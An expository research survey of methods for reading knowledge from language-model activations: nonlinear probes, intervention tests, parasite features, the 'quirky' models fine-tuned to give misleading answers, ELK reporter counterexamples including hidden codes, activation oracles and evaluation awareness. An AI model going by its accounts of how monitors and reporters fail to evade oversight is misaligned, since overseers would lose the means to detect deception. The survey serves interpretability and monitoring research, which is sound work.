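The researcher stops at one unit because a second adds nothing. With one unit, the probe on the activations beats the probe on the three facts by 11 points. From a, b and c alone, a probe with a linear part and one ReLU unit can get at most seven of the eight combinations right, so the activations must contain more than the separate facts, in this case a partial comparison of them. With two units, a probe can work out the whole answer from a, b and c, and the difference disappears. With 64 units, the two probes score 98% and 97%, so a researcher who started there would have missed the predictor's contribution.

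Accuracy on the random control labels hardly changes as the probe grows to two units but reaches 88% at 64, so much of a wide probe's score could also come from memorizing words.

A single ReLU unit can get stuck during training, especially if it outputs zero on every example, so step 3 needs several starts. The procedure also depends on the list of facts. If the activations contain a fourth fact that makes the answer easy to infer, the gain at one unit may come from that fact instead of from any comparison by the predictor.

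Of the classes covered so far, MLP probes are the most flexible and the hardest to interpret. With one unit, a researcher can check what the weighted sum u·h tracks. With dozens, two training runs can reach the same accuracy with quite different units, and individual units may not correspond to facts. Low-rank quadratic probes are easier to inspect, and truncated polynomials did at least as well as MLPs of the same size at detecting harmful prompts, so both are worth trying first. A wide MLP is still useful when only accuracy matters, as in some monitoring, or as a rough check for information that the simpler probes missed.

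## Testing a positive result by intervention and on harder questions

A probe that passes its controls may still be reading information that the predictor never uses. To test for this, researchers can change what the probe reads in the activations and check whether the predictor's behaviour changes to match. The probe may also be working out the last step of the answer itself. To test for that, they can train it on easy questions and test it on questions that it couldn't plausibly solve alone.

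In the first section, a quadratic probe couldn't distinguish a predictor that later compares the facts a and b from one that never does, because both had the same activations at the probed layer. An intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the first predictor outputs ab and the second outputs a + b. Each fact has its own direction, so a researcher can flip b and record how each output changes.

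| a | Change in ab when b goes from +1 to −1 | Change in a + b |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | +2 | −2 |

The first predictor is the only one in which the effect of b depends on a. This test needs only two linear directions, even though the probe is quadratic. It shows that later layers combine the two facts, but it doesn't show that the predictor had already combined them at the probed layer.

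A fact is harder to edit when it has no direction of its own. The Othello-GPT study used gradient descent on the activations to change its nonlinear probe's output. A more general method is to learn new coordinates in which the fact can be swapped.

### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

The method starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. For example, a network might be given four objects and have to decide whether the first two and the last two are either both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. One possible algorithm first computes a (whether the first two objects match) and b (whether the last two match), then checks whether a and b are equal.

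An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on two inputs, called the base and the source. It replaces one intermediate value in the base run with the value from the source run, then finishes the computation.

| | First pair | Second pair | a | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ◆ ◆ | ● ■ | same | different | no |
| Source | ◆ ■ | ● ● | different | same | no |
| Base with a from the source | | | different | different | yes |

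If part of the network's activations plays the role of *a*, swapping that part between the two runs should also change the network's answer from no to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which the edited network and the edited algorithm give the same answer.

The relevant part is rarely a set of individual activations. Suppose two activations store the facts as

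h = a·(0.6, 0.8) + b·(−0.8, 0.6)

With a = b = 1, h is (−0.2, 1.4), and with a = b = −1 it is (0.2, −1.4). Copying only the first activation from the second vector into the first gives (0.2, 1.4), from which both facts still read as positive. An alignment map φ solves this by rewriting h in other coordinates, here with a rotation that turns the two vectors into (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the first coordinate across now gives (−1, 1), and rotating back gives (−1.4, −0.2), which is what the network would produce for a = −1 and b = 1.

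The map has to be invertible so that the edited coordinates can be put back into the network. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, researchers train φ by gradient descent so that the edited network gives the algorithm's answers. The original version allows φ to be only a rotation. Because the algorithm's answers serve as training labels, an alignment map can learn to do some of the computation itself, just as a probe can.

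### Near-perfect alignment with untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are, and different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm.

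The proof works because, with countably many inputs, swapping coordinates creates only countably many new combinations, while uncountably many activation vectors lead to any given output. The inverse map can therefore send each new combination to an unused vector that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Such a map amounts to a lookup table covering every possible swap, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find this map.

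In practice, training often found something close. The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks, and the most complex of them exceeded 80% intervention accuracy on the four-object task when applied to a small network with random weights. The language-model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm tracks whether the second mention of a name repeats the first person or the second.

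Pythia-410M began to learn this task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage, even before training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet the nonlinear map aligned their untrained versions perfectly and their trained versions somewhat less well. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so only the experiments support these results.

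A network that can't do a task gives the right answers here because the map computes them. The map can decode the sentence from the activations and write back activations that make the later layers output the right name. Without a swap, the inverse map undoes φ, and the untrained network gives its usual wrong answers. A network that succeeds only after an edit must be getting its answers from the edit, so intervention accuracy should always appear next to the network's own accuracy. Even with linear maps, intervention accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own.

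Intervention therefore doesn't validate an unrestricted readout. A powerful probe can work out an answer that the predictor never reached, and a powerful alignment map can also make the predictor output that answer. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they may miss nonlinearly stored variables. With more flexible maps, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and it repeats the earlier dispute about probes. In practice, the maps they tested had limits, and one of the three algorithms for the four-object task stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear maps still being too small.

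### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false positives, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrate. When φ is linear and the intervention swaps one coordinate, the edit is

h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w

The edit reads along direction r and writes along direction w. In a rotation, r and w are the same. Other invertible linear maps require only that r·w = 1, so w can contain any amount of an unrelated direction that affects the output.

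Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence's subject is male (−1) or female (+1), and another makes the model write "are" when positive and "is" when negative. "The man next to the counter" has the activations (−1, −1), and the same sentence with "woman" has (1, −1). With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping from the second sentence into the first gives

(−1, −1) + 2·(1, 1) = (1, 1)

so the model now writes "are". The experiment seems to show that women take plural verbs. In fact, the map has connected a direction that separates the inputs to another that steers the output, and the model itself never connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first direction and sit far enough from the threshold at which the second changes the output. A similar theorem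 with stricter conditions covers rotations.

They found this gender rule in Pythia-1B using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The rule is easy to dismiss because the unedited model doesn't follow it. Their second case is more troubling because the model does solve the task. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an existing interpretability benchmark includes the carried 1 as a plausible intermediate variable. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't align this variable with the model, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

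Several checks suggest that this alignment was also a parasite:

- The inputs with and without a carry separated along one direction, while the output changed along a perpendicular one. For real subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.
- Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
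- The same method could make the presence of a carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

The last check is the most convincing. A real carry changes the sum by 10, so a method that can produce a change of 7 just as well can't be evidence for a carry. The removal test is weaker because a network can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Llama could still store a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

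### Generalization as a reply

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the theorem about unrestricted maps. They accept that if the map is unrestricted, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network. But they deny that all such implementations are explanatory. People want explanations that predict what a system will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map offers little hope of that.

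One of the experiments on language models supports them. The nonlinear map worked on new sentences when the training and test sets shared the same names, but failed when the names differed, so an ordinary train-test split would have missed the problem. Geiger and colleagues also overstate the difficulty when they write that even multilayer reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps. This was true of one algorithm for the four-object task, but other alignments were nearly perfect.

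Held-out inputs are less effective against parasites. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map so that the topic of a review controlled its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They trained on words such as "movie" and "dinner" and tested on new nouns and adjectives. Swapping the topic there still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more probable relative to the other one. This is unsurprising because the model represents both topic and sentiment in ways that apply to new words, so a parasite that connects the two directions applies to new words too.

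A better version of the reply would require the alignment to predict what the predictor does without any edits. The topic rule predicts that Llama will call an "impressive" breakfast negative, but Llama has no tendency to do this. When the predictor solves the task, its mistakes are more informative. If Llama gets a sum wrong by 10, a carry variable that it actually uses should often have the wrong value on that sum. Llama makes so few mistakes on two-digit addition that this test would need harder sums.

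It also isn't clear how often language models require nonlinear alignment maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had found a nonlinearly stored variable that causally affects a pretrained large language model's output. Their clearest positive case is a small recurrent network that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences. It stores each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as the length along that direction, so several symbols can share one line.

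### Easy questions for training and hard ones for testing

Another test, based on the factoring argument from the first section, is to train the probe only on easy questions and then evaluate it on hard ones. If the probe is too weak to solve the hard questions itself, it can succeed on them only if the predictor has already done most of the computation.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 sets of yes/no questions for such tests. They fine-tuned eight language models on each set, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice". When the prompt mentioned "Bob", it learned to make systematic errors, as people with misconceptions often do. In the addition set, for example, the model had to say whether a stated sum was right, and for Bob it accepted a sum only if the first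 digit was one too high.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to say, because the two are the same there. Bob's prompts separate them. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the gap that a probe recovered:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe that predicts Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. It reads the activations after adding "yes" and after adding "no" to the same question. On Bob's prompts, it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

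The hardest test trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and evaluated it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The probe's AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap. This figure combines the effects of two changes, from easy to hard questions and from truthful to untruthful prompts. The share recovered varied by dataset, from 40% on science questions to 92% on the sentiment of reviews and on which hemisphere a city is in, excluding two datasets whose floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful percentage.

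All seven methods in the study were linear, but a more flexible probe wouldn't necessarily recover the rest. When Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on the correct answers in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's. A linear probe could therefore read the correct answers, but the one trained on easy questions had found a somewhat different direction. A more flexible probe would have had even more ways to fit the easy questions.

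Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to output. The study therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on its own kind of question as it did at any layer. Most of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which makes only a restricted change to each weight matrix. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the best method's recovered share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. A model that had learned to mislead throughout its training might store the truth less accessibly than either kind of fine-tuned model.

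### Harder questions for richer probes

A linear probe can't add two numbers, so its success on hard additions is good evidence that the model added them. A quadratic or multilayer probe needs a more demanding test. If the model has computed the correct sum and separately stored the sum given in the statement, such a probe can compare the two itself, as in the agreement example. Its success would still show that the model did the addition, but not that the model determined whether the statement was true.

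The test questions for a richer class of probes must therefore be hard for that class. A researcher can check this by training the same kind of probe on the hard questions, with correct labels but only word vectors as input. If that probe fails despite plenty of training data, a probe that succeeds on the predictor's activations is unlikely to be working out the answers itself.

Some studies have run parts of this test. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained two kinds of truthfulness probe, one linear and one with three hidden layers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on clinical knowledge but only 0.61 on abstract algebra. These topics differ in more than difficulty, so the gap doesn't show how well the probe would generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

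Comparing the probe with classifiers that see only the text makes such results more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed for the capabilities a user's request calls for, then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% on ordinary requests to 60.5% on the misleading ones, while the best text-only classifier's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 38.6%. The probe's lead grew from 8 points to almost 22, so it was using something these classifiers couldn't get from the wording.

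*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) instead tried to estimate how much of a probe's score came from what the language model had learned. It compared a linear probe with two sizes of multilayer probe. With the smaller multilayer probe, adjusting for the probe's own contribution reduced one measure of knowledge from about 52% to about 4% and another from about 48% to about 12%. Deeper probes generally scored higher both before and after the adjustment, so a more powerful probe can reveal more of what the model learned while also contributing more to the score itself.

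### Passing both tests

The two tests support a strong conclusion only if they examine the same representation. Suppose a direction r tracks the correct answer on hard questions, but the predictor never uses it. A probe along r still passes the test on hard questions, and an edit that reads r but writes to an unrelated steering direction passes the intervention test.

Changing the activations only along r itself, with no separately trained direction, closes this particular loophole. Removing r and checking whether the predictor gets worse at hard questions provides further evidence. However, the direction that reads an answer best may not be the best one to edit. Mallen and colleagues found that the difference between the class means affected the models' outputs far more than the logistic regression direction did, even though the two recovered almost the same share of the gap on Bob's hard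 questions (69% and 68%).

When a restricted probe passes both tests in this form, we can reasonably conclude that the predictor did most of the computation needed to reach the answer and that its later layers use the result. A quadratic or multilayer probe may still compute the final comparison itself. The tests also do not show that the probe tracks the truth rather than what a well-informed person would believe. These coincide even on the hardest questions in the quirky datasets, because people can look up or calculate the answers.

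## Fixed limits, unrestricted reporters and the worst case

A probe can pass all these tests on one predictor and fail on the next. Christiano and colleagues want a method of training reporters that works however the predictor reasons. They look for a counterexample to every proposal, and reject a method if they can describe a possible predictor, however unlikely, for which it produces a dishonest reporter.

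In their main test case, the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose links show which ones depend on which. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match, while the human simulator sets it using only the actions and the video.

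*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) argues that the human simulator is only one of many reporters that work out answers themselves. Such a reporter need not aim to please people. It fails on hard questions because it learned to reason by training on questions that people can answer, which doesn't teach it to answer harder ones.

### Penalties on size, time and inputs

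A penalty on size may not favour a translator over a human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world and the translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor. The translator's size depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours, while the simulator's depends only on the person's model. If the question is how many people are in a room, the translation may be short when the predictor represents the room as solid objects, longer when it represents it as molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields.

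Here is an invented case in which the translator always needs 0.1% as many weights as the predictor.

| Predictor | Translator | Human simulator | Cap that admits only the translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 1 million | 20 million | Between 1 and 20 million |
| 100 billion weights | 100 million | 20 million | None |

For the larger predictor, a cap of 50 million weights excludes the translator but allows the simulator, and a cap of 10 million excludes both. Most of the probes in earlier sections are probably too small to simulate a person, but they may also be too small to translate. In that case, training produces either nothing useful or a shortcut that works only on the easy questions.

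Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty on computation time. The simulator has to run inference through the person's whole model to answer even one question, while the translator might just look up the answer. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to check so many of them that it is slower than the simulator.

This penalty is still more promising than the one on size, because some inference problems take a great deal of computation. The translator can reuse the predictor's solution, while the simulator must solve the problem itself. The factoring argument also relies on this advantage. But it only helps if the training questions include such problems and the predictor has solved them. If the video shows an encrypted message, probably neither reporter can give its meaning, so the question doesn't favour the translator.

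Another approach is to limit how many activations the reporter can read, as a k-sparse probe does. Several of the 197 proposals submitted when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas took this approach. *ELK prize results* explains how each version could fail. A small fixed set of activations isn't enough if the predictor stores a list of claims about the world and each claim's position in the list depends on what the predictor detected earlier.

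Letting the reporter choose different activations for each input avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a robber first tampers undetectably with the camera and then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, its activations already determine what a person will believe, but not yet whether the theft takes place. A reporter penalized for reading more can read only the activations up to that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

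Other proposals rewarded reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state, because two situations can produce the same video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator doesn't. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed.

For example, suppose a person who saw the video would put the chance of a theft at 10%. The reporter converts the activations into an arbitrary number from 1 to 10 and reports a theft whenever it gets a 1. Its answers vary with the activations and match the person's uncertainty, but they are unrelated to whether a theft took place. So a reporter whose answers depend on the activations may still not be reading the fact from them.

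These counterexamples don't prove the problem is unsolvable. When Christiano and colleagues published their report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### How complex a translation can be

If the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, no practical method is guaranteed to find it. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued that solving the problem therefore requires a reason to believe that correct translations can't be too complex. Whether such a reason exists depends on what counts as knowledge, and he distinguished three levels.

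The most demanding level counts everything that anyone could infer from the predictor's state. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to be able to report how they will fall, even if the predictor never computed that. The reporter could therefore need to do unlimited inference.

The middle level counts only what a short, fast program could extract from a record of the predictor's computation. In Demski's provisional definition, the program first outputs whether it can settle the question in the current situation and, if so, gives the answer. Its length K and running time T must satisfy

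K + log T < L

for some chosen limit L. With K in bits and logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Someone who owns an encrypted book about a sorting algorithm doesn't know the algorithm in this sense, because decrypting the book would take too long.

The program must be right whenever it gives an answer, so a one-line program that always answers yes doesn't qualify. Demski acknowledged a loophole, since a program could answer only in one situation that it detects. The definition is also strict enough to exclude a program that is right 95% of the time. A translation that takes little compute to run may still be very hard to find.

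At the least demanding level, the predictor must also know that it knows. Someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons might still predict its behaviour exactly as a chemist would. In a sense they would know the chemistry without knowing that they know it. Demski had no formal definition for this level, but he suggested that deception requires this kind of knowledge. A method that covered only this level might therefore still prevent deception.

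A researcher at ARC replied with a different definition. The predictor knows a fact if it behaves differently depending on the fact and thereby makes better predictions. Christiano and colleagues include a similar condition in their informal criteria for knowledge, and the intervention tests in the previous section check for something close to it. If a fact has to play a part in the predictor's own computation, there is some hope that

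complexity of the translator ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + a term for the person's concepts

Nobody has proved this bound, and even if it holds, it wouldn't make any fixed readout class safe. The translator in the table has 0.1% as many weights as the predictor, but it would exceed any fixed cap once the predictor grew large enough. A cap could grow with the predictor, but it would eventually be large enough to allow a human simulator too.

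### Language models as reporters

Some researchers now use whole language models as reporters. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, in which one language model answers open-ended questions about another's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such reporters on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle starts as a copy of the predictor and works as follows:

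1. Run the predictor on a text and record activation vectors from one layer.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer's number, one placeholder token per vector and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
3. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, add the recorded vector v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the length of h: h_new = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

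The oracle trained on about a million examples. It learned to answer questions about the predictor's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the recorded tokens.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that the oracle receives only each activation vector's direction because of the rescaling. It couldn't read a fact that a predictor stored purely in a vector's length. A quadratic probe could, because the squared length is a sum of squares. So an oracle with billions of weights can miss information that a small probe can read.

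Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that used the model's internals did so 4% of the time. Across four tests of this kind, the best oracles matched or beat every other method on three, including methods that only prompt the model. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and, because they never learned to express uncertainty, frequently answer even when their confidence is low.

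### Reading the activations or guessing

An oracle might also recover the predictor's input from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using reporters trained with LatentQA. They first asked the reporters for facts such as a country's currency. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reporter and an ordinary copy of the model that received only the text both had an average accuracy of 0.64.

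They then trained another network to reconstruct the input text from the activations of one layer. When an ordinary Llama answered from the reconstructed text, its average accuracy was again 0.64. A reporter could therefore get its whole score on this benchmark by recovering the input and working out the answer from it, much as a human simulator would.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports. They trained the predictor, the reporter or both on these facts. The table gives the reporter's accuracy across six kinds of fact.

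| Trained on the invented facts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Reporter only | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the reporter supplied answers itself. The predictor had never seen the invented foods, so even a lucky guess among them had to come from the reporter's own knowledge.

The zeros are harder to interpret because the correct answers were made-up words that were new to the reporter, so it would have had to spell them out from the activations. It might have read familiar answers more easily.

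Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test supports this. They also invented people, but gave them ordinary attributes, such as pizza as a favourite food, in combinations that couldn't be guessed from the names. Oracles for three open models identified the attributes about 14% of the time from a prompt containing only a person's name, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles hadn't learned these facts in training, so they were probably reading some of them from the activations.

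A reporter can also fail to report information that has reached it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, repeated the secret-word test on Qwen3-8B with five words. In the setting with the clearest results, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models that hid a different word scored 71%, and those trained on models that hid the same word scored 35%. Linear probes could still find the word inside this last group, so the information had reached them. These oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but rarely helped to answer the questions.

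Researchers already use oracles to study what models believe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in deployment. It presents the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last. This doesn't solve the problem Li and colleagues found, because the oracle could recover the prompt and judge for itself whether it looks like a test.

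### Text that has to rebuild the activations

A newer method uses no labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

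Training no longer rewards the reporter for matching people's answers, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea, rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. The counterexample was that the reporter could use a hidden code, passing on information through its choice of wording or through arbitrary answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

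The description could also just restate the input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes the second model as a shortened language model, so the second model might rebuild the activation by processing the restated text much as the predictor processed the input. The description would then contain no information about what the predictor worked out from the input. The paper does not call an implausible description false, because the description might still be true of the underlying computation.

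### Evidence about one fact in one model

Small probes are easier to check for this problem because they start without any knowledge of the world. When Li and colleagues trained both models on the invented facts, a linear probe on the predictor's activations averaged 0.25 accuracy on people absent from the probe's training data, and the reporter averaged 0.24. Neither is high, given that each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers. But the probe had no knowledge of its own about these people that it could have used to answer. A researcher could confirm this by training the same probe on a predictor that never learned the facts, which is a version of the untrained-network control.

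The worst-case arguments show that any fixed limit could fail on some predictor, but they don't undermine a result of this kind, which concerns one fact in a predictor that the researcher can test directly. After further training, the predictor may store the fact differently, so the researcher has to repeat the tests. The worst case matters more when a probe finds nothing, because the translation may have been too complex for the probe. The lack of an alarm from a monitor is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has no knowledge of tampering.
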